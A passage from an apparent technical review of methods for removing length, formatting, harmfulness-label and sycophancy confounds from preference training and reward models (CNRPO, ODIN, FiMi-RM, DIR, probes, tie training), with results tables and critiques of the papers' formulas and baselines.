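For the tests on text, Afzali and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and trained every method for three passes over the data. The length experiments used UltraFeedback, with an auxiliary set of 7,000 comparisons, half of them biased. To build the biased half, they ranked a pool of comparisons by the difference in length between the two responses, took those with the largest differences, and marked the longer response as chosen.

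On the conference page, Afzali and colleagues describe experiments on both synthetic and real-world datasets. The responses come from real datasets, but the researchers added the confounds themselves. The experiments therefore show how CNRPO handles a confound when the developer knows what it is and has matching examples.

GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The table also gives the average answer length in tokens and the share of answers longer than the starting model's.

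| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Length | Longer than start | Win rate, 50% biased | Length | Longer than start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2 | 407 | 56.6% | 35.5 | 418 | 60.5% |
| IPO | 45.2 | 372 | 59.9% | 43.3 | 426 | 61.2% |
| rDPO | 57.0 | 450 | 69.1% | 58.3 | 472 | 74.3% |
| cDPO | 33.5 | 366 | 54.6% | 29.4 | 361 | 52.6% |
| CNRPO | 48.9 | 363 | 52.6% | 46.2 | 352 | 55.3% |

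CNRPO's average answer was 11% shorter than DPO's at the lower level of bias and 16% shorter at the higher one, and CNRPO beat the starting model more often than DPO did. But its win rates were still below 50%, so the judge did not prefer its answers to the starting model's. Only rDPO had a win rate above 50%, and it wrote the longest answers.

rDPO corrects for random flips and has no information about length, so its lead is a problem for the claim that removing the confound improves the answers. The judge may simply have liked long answers. However, its instructions awarded a fifth of the points for conciseness, which should have worked in CNRPO's favour. A length-controlled win rate would help to decide between these explanations.

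With 150 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 4 points. At 30% bias, CNRPO's 12.7-point lead over DPO is probably real. Its 3.7-point lead over IPO could easily be chance, and so could rDPO's 8-point lead over CNRPO. At 50% bias, rDPO's lead grows to 12 points. The differences in length are also less certain than they appear from the averages. At 30% bias, DPO's answers were longer than the starting model's in 56.6% of cases and CNRPO's in 52.6%, a gap of about one standard error.

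The judge always saw the starting model's answer first. This treats the trained models alike, but a preference for either the first or second answer would shift all the win rates relative to 50%, including CNRPO's. The judge's instructions also give inconsistent scoring scales, with scores from 0 to 4 on each criterion in one place and scores of 0 or 1 in another.

In one published example, a user says that they have a document to summarise and asks for help. The starting model and the CNRPO model both offer to help and ask for the document. The DPO model first discusses the term "humanitarian crisis", which the user never mentioned, and then asks for the document. Its answer is longer but also plainly worse, so a reader who preferred the CNRPO answer might not have been reacting to length.

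### Doubts about the baselines

The cDPO results may come from an incorrectly implemented loss. The cDPO loss in the appendix has its two weights swapped, so the recorded label gets weight ε and the reversed label gets 1 − ε, with ε below one half. Code that followed this formula would train the model against its labels. Since the injected labels favour long answers, the model should then write shorter answers and score badly, as the table shows for cDPO.

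The formula may equally be a misprint. The appendix also prints a DPO loss in which each policy's probability is divided by itself, so every log-ratio is zero and the model could learn nothing, yet DPO clearly changed the model. The IPO formula has an error too, since at β = 0.5 it sets the target for the difference in log-ratios to 2 instead of the standard 1.

More seriously, none of the baselines is designed to control length. Afzali and colleagues discuss R-DPO, SimPO and Lu and colleagues' SamPO, but test none of them, concluding that existing remedies either struggle to control length or make the model worse. R-DPO would have been the most useful comparison, because it needs neither auxiliary data nor a marker. Without it, the experiments cannot show that a learned biased policy removes the effect of length any better than a token count does.

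### Results on harmfulness

The harmfulness experiments used Anthropic's HH data. For the biased auxiliary examples, Afzali and colleagues took harmlessness comparisons in which a reward model scored one response as much more harmful than the other, and reversed their labels. The unbiased examples came from the helpfulness part of the dataset. To create the main training data, the researchers reversed the labels of randomly chosen harmlessness comparisons.

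They then used a reward model based on Llama-2-7B to score answers to 250 test prompts. Higher scores mean more harmful answers.

| Method | 5% reversed | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.51 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| IPO | 3.34 | 3.25 | 3.57 |
| rDPO | 3.38 | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| cDPO | 3.76 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| CNRPO | 2.54 | 2.72 | 2.94 |

CNRPO had the lowest score at every noise level, but its lead over the best alternative shrank from 0.80 at 5% noise to 0.34 at 15%. This does not fit the paper's conclusion that the method does especially well at higher noise. A simpler explanation is that the offset discourages harmful answers whether or not the labels are wrong. In that case, CNRPO behaves here like MODPO, adding harmlessness as a separate goal, and the result is little evidence that it can repair bad labels.

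A reward model's estimates of harm also guided the choice of auxiliary examples, so CNRPO, unlike the other methods, had information about roughly what the test would measure. Because the unbiased examples rewarded helpfulness, the marked model could learn to be helpful as well as harmful, and stage two would then subtract both. The experiment's results include no measure of helpfulness, so a model that refused every request might have scored very well.

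### Two confounds at once

In the final experiment, Afzali and colleagues started with clean helpfulness comparisons and added two groups, each a tenth as large: harmlessness comparisons with reversed labels, and helpfulness comparisons in which the chosen response was already much longer than the rejected one. They trained both markers for five passes over auxiliary data in which each confound affected a quarter of the examples.

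| Method | Length | Longer than start | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 380 | 50.6% | 2.60 |
| IPO | 358 | 47.9% | 2.50 |
| rDPO | 396 | 50.9% | 2.49 |
| cDPO | 389 | 50.6% | 2.62 |
| CNRPO | 324 | 44.9% | 2.21 |

CNRPO's answers were the shortest and least harmful. But plain DPO's answers were longer than the starting model's only about half the time, so the added comparisons evidently did not create a strong length bias for CNRPO to remove. At these settings the exponent on the reference policy is 1.5, which by itself favours short answers and could explain some of the reduction in length.

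The labels in the length group were also the original human ones. Some annotators may have chosen the longer response because it was better, so the experiment has no known length-bias errors to correct. It does not report a win rate either, so we cannot tell whether the shorter answers were any good.

### Later approaches

Afzali and colleagues also wanted to test social biases, but lacked suitable datasets. *C2PO* (2026) addresses both stereotypes and structural biases, in which a model relies on superficial features of a text. It uses counterfactual signals to find the features that cause a bias and suppresses them during preference training. It reports reducing both kinds of bias while preserving general ability.

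*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, 2026) trains on an augmented dataset with a modified Bradley-Terry model to reduce length bias while teaching the model to follow explicit instructions about length. Penalising every long answer could make those instructions harder to learn. The approach has versions for DPO and for reward models.

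## Taking confounds out of a reward model

A developer who trains a separate reward model can correct it before any policy learns from it. The corrected model can then guide reinforcement learning, pick the best of several responses, or relabel comparisons for DPO. Some corrections change the reward model's training, while others adjust the model afterwards. Most of this work concerns response length.

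### A second expert that absorbs length

Shen and colleagues train two reward models together and keep only one. The main expert is supposed to learn quality and the bias expert to learn length. Each gives a probability that the chosen response is better, and a product of experts multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the result. Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, multiplying the odds adds the margins, so the loss is

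−log σ(m_main + m_bias).

The bias expert's margin works like the offset in R-DPO, so the main expert learns little from comparisons that length already explains. PPO then uses the main expert alone. (The paper's own formula takes logarithms of the raw scores. Some of the scores in its results are negative and have no logarithm, so the researchers presumably meant the version with probabilities.)

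The bias expert is meant to learn length without being given an explicit definition of it. It has 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main expert, and trains at a higher learning rate. Shen and colleagues also add random noise to its token embeddings to blur the meaning of the text and leave only coarse features such as length.

But the loss depends only on the sum of the two margins, so it doesn't prevent the bias expert from learning to judge quality. In a test with experts of different sizes, the bias expert's accuracy was within one point of the main expert's at every size, and reached 66.7% at 7.1 billion parameters. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a test set drawn from HH, which imply that always picking the longer response would be right only about 58% of the time. A bias expert with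 66.7% accuracy must therefore have learned more than length, and the main expert may miss some of what it learned.

The method reduced length bias but did not remove it. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. PPO lengthened Alpaca's answers on HH by 14% with the corrected reward model and by 34% with an ordinary one. BLOOMZ's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose slightly, from 66.9% to 67.5%. Human judges gave the corrected Alpaca policy a 57% win rate against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half, but they saw only a limited number of samples.

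### ODIN: separate heads for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tell the model explicitly what to separate. Their reward model has one shared network with two linear output layers, or heads. The quality head gives a score r_Q and the length head gives a score r_L. Training minimises the sum of three losses, the last two multiplied by adjustable weights:

- **Ranking:** −log σ( [r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen)] − [r_Q(rejected) + r_L(rejected)] )
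- **Length:** |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)
- **Orthogonality:** |W_Q · W_L|

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the quality and length heads. The ranking loss trains the two heads to predict the labels together. The length loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The orthogonality loss reduces the overlap between the features the heads use. After training, the developer discards the length head.

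One weakness is that the batch mixes responses to different prompts. The ranking loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so the model can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt without changing the loss. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 tokens, another has answers of 500 and 550, and in each pair the shorter answer scores 0 and the longer scores 1. Lowering both scores for the second prompt by about 0.11 brings the correlation between length and score across all four answers to zero, yet the longer answer in each pair still scores 1 point higher. *One Bias After Another* similarly warns that corrections based on statistics pooled over prompts may not carry over to choosing among answers to a single prompt.

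Pearson correlation also misses curved relationships. If average rewards are 0, 1 and 0 at lengths of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, the correlation is zero although length strongly affects the reward.

### FiMi-RM: fitting the curve first

Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM to remove curved relationships. They first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias. A small second network, the fitting model, then learns to predict the reward from the number of tokens alone. Its loss is

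−|ρ(r, f(length))|,

where f(length) is its prediction. The reward r stays fixed during this step.

In the final stage, the reward model minimises

−log σ(m) + |ρ(r, f(length))|,

with the fitting model held fixed. The two networks take turns, switching every eight training steps, so the fitting model can find any length bias that remains or appears in a new form.

The loss still contains a Pearson correlation, but f can be any curve. The curve that correlates best with the reward is the average reward at each length. If this curve is uncorrelated with the reward, the average reward must be the same at every length, which is a much stronger condition than ODIN's. But FiMi-RM still pools responses to different prompts, so the weakness with prompt constants remains.

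The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that matched the slope for short answers would therefore penalise long ones too heavily.

The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons from HH and tested them on 5,000 more. They then used each reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons for DPO. GPT-4 compared each resulting policy with the model before DPO, and the table gives its length-controlled win rate.

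| Reward model | Accuracy, all | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Win rate after DPO | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 254 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 244 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 174 |
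| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 | 57.4 | 267 |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 250 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 | 58.0 | 214 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 189 |

ODIN changed the reward models only moderately, while FiMi-RM nearly equalised Gemma's accuracy on the two groups. When the reward model picked the best of eight responses, FiMi-RM also had the highest length-controlled win rates, at 72.6% for Qwen and 66.7% for Gemma. ODIN reached 71.4% and 63.5%, and the uncorrected models reached 68.3% and 62.9%.

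Overall accuracy hardly changed because gains on one group of comparisons offset losses on the other. When annotators had chosen the longer response, FiMi-RM scored the shorter one higher on 26% of comparisons with Qwen and 31% with Gemma, up from 19% for both. A model that always picked the longer response would score 100% on this group, so Zhao and colleagues argue that the earlier accuracy came partly from this shortcut. But some of the longer responses were presumably better, and these figures do not distinguish the effect of removing the shortcut from new mistakes. The higher win rates suggest that the correction helped on balance.

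### DIR: removing information about length

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent. Its method, DIR, can therefore handle curved relationships and confounds that are categories rather than numbers.

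Let Y be the reward model's prediction of which response is better, and b the confound, here whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. DIR aims to maximise

I(Y; prompt and responses) − λ · I(Y; b),

where I is mutual information and λ sets the strength of the correction. Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so DIR replaces each with a bound.

The first term is at least a constant plus the average log-probability that the reward model assigns to the labels. Maximising this lower bound is the same as minimising the ordinary reward-model loss.

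For the second term, let H be the network's final internal representation of the two responses. The model computes Y from H, and a computation cannot add information about b, so I(Y; b) ≤ I(H; b). Li and colleagues then use an upper bound called CLUB:

I(H; b) ≤ E[log q(b|H)] − E′[log q(b|H)].

Here q is a small classifier that predicts from H which response is longer. The first average uses the true pairs of H and b, and the second matches each H with values of b from other comparisons in the batch. The estimate is zero if the classifier predicts the true values no better than the mismatched ones.

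The bound holds if q gives the true probabilities. The right side then exceeds I(H; b) by the average over b of log p(b) − E_H[log p(b|H)]. This gap is never negative, because p(b) is the average of p(b|H) and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If the classifier is inaccurate, the bound can fail. For example, a classifier that ignores H gives an estimate of zero, however much H reveals about length.

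Each training step therefore has two parts:

1. The classifier, a two-layer network, practises guessing b from the difference between the two responses' representations.
2. The reward model minimises its ordinary loss plus λ times the CLUB estimate.

The paper prints the CLUB term in the loss with a minus sign, which would reward the model for keeping information about length. The surrounding text makes clear that the term is meant to penalise this information, so an implementation of DIR needs a plus sign instead.

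Because b compares two responses to the same prompt, the model cannot reduce the penalty by shifting all the scores for a prompt. But b records only which response is longer, so a difference of one token counts the same as a difference of 500.

Mutual information also ignores the direction of a preference. Suppose every pair were like the earlier confounded one, in which 58% of labels favour the longer answer but careful readers would prefer it only 40% of the time. The labels would carry 0.019 bits about which answer is longer and the careful readers' choices would carry 0.029 bits, so DIR would penalise the correct preference more than the confounded one. A reward model made completely independent of length would prefer the longer answer 50% of the time, which is closer to the correct 40% than the labels are but still wrong. ODIN and FiMi-RM have the same limitation, because they penalise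 the absolute value of a correlation.

### What DIR achieved

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on about 80,000 comparisons. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style distorts a reward model's scores, the correlation between reward and length was 0.53 for the ordinary model and 0.47 for DIR. Length therefore still accounted for 22% of the variation in reward, down from 28%. Some of the remaining correlation could be legitimate, if the longer answers in RM-Bench are better.

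They then used several reward models to train two policies with PPO and averaged the results over nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. TriviaQA strongly affects the first policy's average, so the table also gives that average without it.

| Reward model or correction | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nine tests | Same policy, without TriviaQA | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
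| Baseline | 62.8 | 66.6 | 55.7 |
| Skywork, an open reward model | 63.3 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 65.0 | 57.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 65.4 | 57.7 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 67.5 | 59.3 |

InfoRM compresses the reward model's whole representation without targeting a particular confound. ALBM adjusts the length correction to the prompt.

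DIR has the highest average in every column, but its lead over the baseline on the first policy shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9 if TriviaQA is left out. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33% to 56%, which may have more to do with how the model formats short answers than with length bias. The gains on the second policy are spread over more tests.

On Arena-Hard, a model judge preferred DIR's answers to the baseline's in 54% of cases with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DIR's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

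Li and colleagues also added the DIR penalty directly to the DPO loss. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate against the base model from 44.1% under plain DPO to 49.1%, while R-DPO reached 46.6%. All three methods gave answers of similar length, at 685 to 701 tokens. With the other policy, the win rates were 38.6% for DPO, 41.0% for R-DPO and 45.3% for DIR. None of the trained models beat the base model, so in these tests DIR mainly made DPO do less harm.

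The method also worked on confounds that the researchers added themselves. In one experiment, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of 40% of responses, more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They then tested the reward models on comparisons in which only the rejected response began with the phrase. The ordinary model was right 82.6% of the time, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%.

In another experiment, they added comparisons in which a bold or list-formatted version of a response beat the plain version. Bold examples made up only 0.7% of the training pairs and list examples 1.4%, yet the ordinary reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51% and 52%. The artificial confounds are easier to remove than length because the added phrase or formatting is unrelated to quality.

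### Subtracting a curve after training

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished one. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + c(length of y).

To estimate c at a given length, they fit a straight line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. They repeat this at every length to get a curve, which they subtract from the scores. The method needs no preference labels, only a set of scored responses.

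As with estimating R-DPO's penalty from the labels, this correction also removes any real advantage of longer answers.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares this regression with a fixed length penalty and with the paper's own method, which changes individual neurons. It tests all three on two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX. On the easy part of RM-Bench the better response also has the more elaborate style, and on the hard part the worse response does. The last two columns show AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO on comparisons that each reward model labelled.

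| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| GRM, neuron method | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 41.9 | 50.1 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 37.8 | 49.7 |
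| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 | 43.1 | 47.1 |
| FsfairX, neuron method | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 51.2 |

Local regression made GRM about equally accurate on the two parts, but it reversed FsfairX's bias. The corrected FsfairX did much better when the better response was plain than when it was elaborate. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed any change.

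The length penalty produced the highest length-controlled win rate with both reward models, and did so again when the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B. It also lowered the raw win rate in all four cases. In three of them, it made answers shorter than before DPO, by up to 20%. Shinoda and colleagues consider this an overcorrection, though the length-controlled scores alone would favour the penalty.

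### Changing individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. They run 500 examples through the reward model and record the activity of every neuron at the last token. For each feature, they select the k neurons whose activity rises most consistently with it and the k whose activity falls most consistently. When the model later scores a response, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples.

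The aim is to estimate how the model would score two responses if they had the same length and style. This works only if the selected neurons encode the confounds and little else. A correlation with length does not establish this, because a neuron that responds to detailed explanations would also be more active on long answers.

Most of the neurons were in early layers, which suggests that the models detect these features before they process much of the meaning. The search for the best values of k selected up to 1.7% of GRM's neurons but less than 0.1% of FsfairX's.

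The changes to the reward models were small. On RewardBench comparisons in which the better response was shorter, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 89.4% for GRM and from 77.9% to 78.0% for FsfairX. When the models labelled new comparisons, the share in which they chose the longer response fell from 54.9% to 51.7% for GRM but did not fall for FsfairX (63.2% before and 63.4% after).

Policies trained on labels from the corrected models still had higher length-controlled win rates in all four tests, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. For FsfairX, reduced length bias cannot explain the gain, because the labels favoured long answers as much as before. The other four features do not obviously explain it either, because the labels favoured exclamation marks and bold text slightly more than before.

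### Removing one direction with a linear probe

The correction in *One Bias After Another* also edits a finished reward model, but it changes only the final representation, a vector h from which the model computes its score. The researchers average h separately over verbose and concise versions of correct answers to about 500 questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents verbosity, called a linear probe.

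The correction removes the part of h that points along p:

h_new = h − (p · h)p.

If the model computes its reward as w · h, where w is a fixed set of weights, the corrected reward is

r_new = r − (w · p)(p · h).

p · h measures the response's verbosity as the model represents it, and w · p measures how much the model already rewards or penalises verbosity. The correction cancels this effect in either direction, so it can raise the scores of long answers in a model that penalises them, which a standard length penalty cannot do.

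The researchers built the length probe from answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. In the table, the accuracy gap is the model's accuracy when the correct solution is verbose minus its accuracy when the correct solution is concise. The other columns show results on RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompts not used to build the probe. Each cell gives the value before and after the correction.

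| Reward model | Accuracy gap on GSM8K, points | Correlation of reward and length, RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 0.61 → 0.07 | 26.4 → 24.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 89.4 → 89.5 |

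On GSM8K, the probe reduced the gap in every model. But even without its preference for long answers, DeBERTa chose the correct solution less than half the time, whether that solution was concise or verbose.

On the unfamiliar data, the probe almost eliminated DeBERTa's correlation with length but raised the correlation in the other four models. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest increase, from 0.37 to 0.44. The researchers argue that this increase came from relaxing an excessive penalty on long answers, not from a failure of the correction, since the model had penalised verbose solutions in GSM8K especially heavily.

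Their explanation fits the formula, because the probe raises the scores of long answers in a model that underrates them. But it assumes that AllenAI-Llama-8B also scores long answers too low outside mathematics, and the RewardBench 2 figures do not establish this. The correlation pools responses to different prompts, so it also depends on whether prompts that get long answers also get high scores.

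A better test compares many answers to the same prompt, so the researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Picking the highest-scoring answer gave a higher length-controlled win rate with four of the five corrected models. However, this test used a new probe built from other AlpacaEval prompts, so it does not show that the GSM8K probe works on open-ended questions. On new GSM8K questions, the correlation fell from 0.08 to 0.01 and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

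Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers don't count this as a meaningful loss because they allowed a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous, since it is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The same technique worked well on hedging. Before correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 23 points, and the probe reduced this drop to nearly zero. The technique failed on sycophancy, a reward for agreeing with the user. On one set of mathematics questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B could answer correctly by itself, a user's wrong suggestion misled it 76% of the time before the correction and 89% afterwards. On questions it got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion helped 96% of the time before the correction and 28% afterwards.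 Agreement with the user seems to share a direction with information the model needs, so removing one also removes the other.

### Prompts that call for longer answers

A reward model whose scores don't depend on length would be wrong on prompts that call for a long answer. According to *One Bias After Another*, Bu, Huo and colleagues observed in 2025 that existing methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect, which hurts later performance.

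Bu and colleagues' remedy, ALBM, adds a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the weights in the reward accordingly. A simple reward of this kind would be

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(y),

where r_Q is a quality score, r_L a length score and w(x) a weight that depends on the prompt. The weight could be high for a request to explain a proof in detail, zero for a question with a one-word answer, and negative if the user asks for brevity. ODIN in effect sets w to zero for every prompt when it discards the length head.

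In Li and colleagues' experiments, ALBM did slightly better than the product of experts on one policy and slightly worse on the other, and DIR did better than both. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, ALBM's answers averaged 722 tokens, compared with 679 for DIR and 754 for the baseline. These tests do not separate prompts that call for long answers from prompts that don't, so they provide little evidence of whether the adaptive part works.

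If the model learns the prompt weight w(x) from the same comparisons, annotators who always lean towards the longer answer will raise the weight for every prompt. The adaptive reward will then favour longer answers because of their bias, even for prompts that don't need them.

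## Changing the data so that the confound stops predicting the label

Correcting a reward model leaves the biased comparisons in place. A developer can instead change the data, by adding comparisons or reweighting existing ones, and then train with an ordinary loss. If quality and the confound vary independently in the resulting data, and annotators judge only quality, the confound doesn't predict the label and relying on it doesn't lower the expected loss.

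Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, each between a longer and a shorter answer. The longer answer is better in 600 of them, and annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time, regardless of length. They therefore choose the longer answer in 56% of comparisons, about the share that Singhal and colleagues found in WebGPT. The developer then adds 200 equally accurately labelled comparisons in which the shorter answer is better.

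| | Before: longer chosen | Before: shorter chosen | After: longer chosen | After: shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 480 | 120 | 480 | 120 |
| Shorter answer is better | 80 | 320 | 120 | 480 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 600 | 600 |

After the change, always picking the longer answer matches only half the labels, while picking the better answer still matches 80%. Even in the original data, length would not have helped a model that judged quality perfectly, because the annotators were equally accurate in both rows. The risk is that a model learns to use length first because length is easier to learn than quality.

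It matters which comparisons the developer changes. If the developer instead discards 120 randomly chosen comparisons that the longer answer won, longer and shorter answers each win 440, and length alone no longer predicts the label. But the annotators now appear less accurate when the longer answer is better. A model that measures quality perfectly would fit these labels best with a penalty of 0.24 on the longer answer.

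Balancing quality and length also fails if length sways the annotators themselves. Suppose they choose the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter. If they also label the 200 new comparisons, they choose the longer answer in 720 of the 1,200, and even a reward model that judged quality perfectly would fit the labels best with a bonus of 0.67 for length. To remove this bonus, the developer needs some comparisons whose correct label can be established without these annotators.

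### Adding comparisons with known labels

Two kinds of added comparison can help. In one, the responses match on the confound but differ in quality, and the better one wins. In the other, they have equal quality but differ on the confound, so neither should win. A reward model can learn from such a neutral pair through a soft label of one half, which gives the loss

½L(m) + ½L(−m).

This loss is lowest at a margin of zero. For a small margin m, it is roughly m²/8 plus a constant, so it penalises any difference in reward that comes from the confound alone.

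RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds neutral pairs with soft labels to the training data for reward models. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) describe this added data as feature-agnostic, meaning that the developer does not have to name the confound. They point out that neutral pairs can be built from answers to other prompts. An answer about gardening and an answer about tax law are equally useless to someone asking about Python, so neither should score higher because of its length or formatting. However, a large reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic but still rely on it in other cases.

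Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses synthetic counterfactuals, which are versions of a response altered to show the effect of changing one thing. Its rubric lists what makes an answer good, so the developer has to describe quality instead of the confound. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes that Crome's researchers did not test it on RM-Bench, the usual test for length and formatting bias.

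The extra data also increases computing time. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reports that RRM and a similar method for length bias keep many added pairs even after filtering.

### How a confound gains weight in DPO

Before proposing a remedy, Moya and colleagues work out how DPO learns a confound. They use a log-linear policy and assume small margins, which makes the loss approximately quadratic. The result is easiest to see with one quality feature and one confound, each scaled so that its average squared difference between two responses is 1. Let μ_q and μ_c be the average differences in quality and in the confound, chosen minus rejected, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. The optimal policy then gives the confound a weight of

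(2/β) · (μ_c − ρμ_q)/(1 − ρ²).

Moya and colleagues identify two ways this weight can differ from zero. The first is mean bias (μ_c ≠ 0), where chosen responses have more of the confound on average. DPO starts to learn this at the first training step. The second is leakage (ρ ≠ 0), where the confound is correlated with quality. They conclude that either one "generically" gives the confound some weight, however much data there is.

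If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on quality, however, μ_c equals ρμ_q when margins are small, and the two effects cancel. This exception is close to the paper's own setting, because the paper assumes that changing the confound alone would not change anyone's preference. For the confound to keep its weight with unlimited data, there must be another cause, such as annotators responding to the confound directly or the model's features missing part of what makes an answer good.

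The formula also explains the penalty of 0.24 in the earlier example. When μ_c is zero but ρ is positive, the weight is negative, so the policy learns to penalise the confound. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which trains models on synthetic preferences about facts, acknowledges the related limit that cancelling the average difference in style does not remove leakage, so its method relies on keeping the amount of training small.

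### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the confound. They pick the winner of each tie at random and train with the usual DPO loss. Each response must be equally likely to win, because always picking the same side would create a new bias.

Ties dilute the confound's influence. Suppose two equally good answers differ in length, and 60% of the labels favour the longer one. Adding an equal number of ties with the same difference in length lowers this share to 55% and halves DPO's target margin, from 0.41 to 0.20.

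More generally, let s be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, and suppose that the squared difference in the confound is k times as large in the ties as in the ordinary comparisons. In the simplest version of the theorem, the confound's weight falls to at most

s/(s + (1 − s)k)

of its original size. If a quarter of the data are ties and k = 5, for example, at most 37.5% of the weight remains. Ties with large differences in the confound therefore achieve more than the same number of ties with small ones.

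This makes ties safer in one respect than R-DPO's length penalty, which can overshoot. Too many ties only bring the policy closer to indifference about length. However, no finite number of ties reduces the confound's weight to zero.

How a developer can build the ties depends on what they know about the confound. If they know what it is, they can change it directly. If they only suspect several, such as length, tone and formatting, they can rewrite responses to vary each one without changing the content. If they don't suspect any, they can pair responses across prompts. Moya and colleagues say that building ties automatically on a large scale is an open problem.

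They tested the method on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not affect quality but were correlated with it in the training data. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model picked the better hotel.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
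|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| DPO with ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

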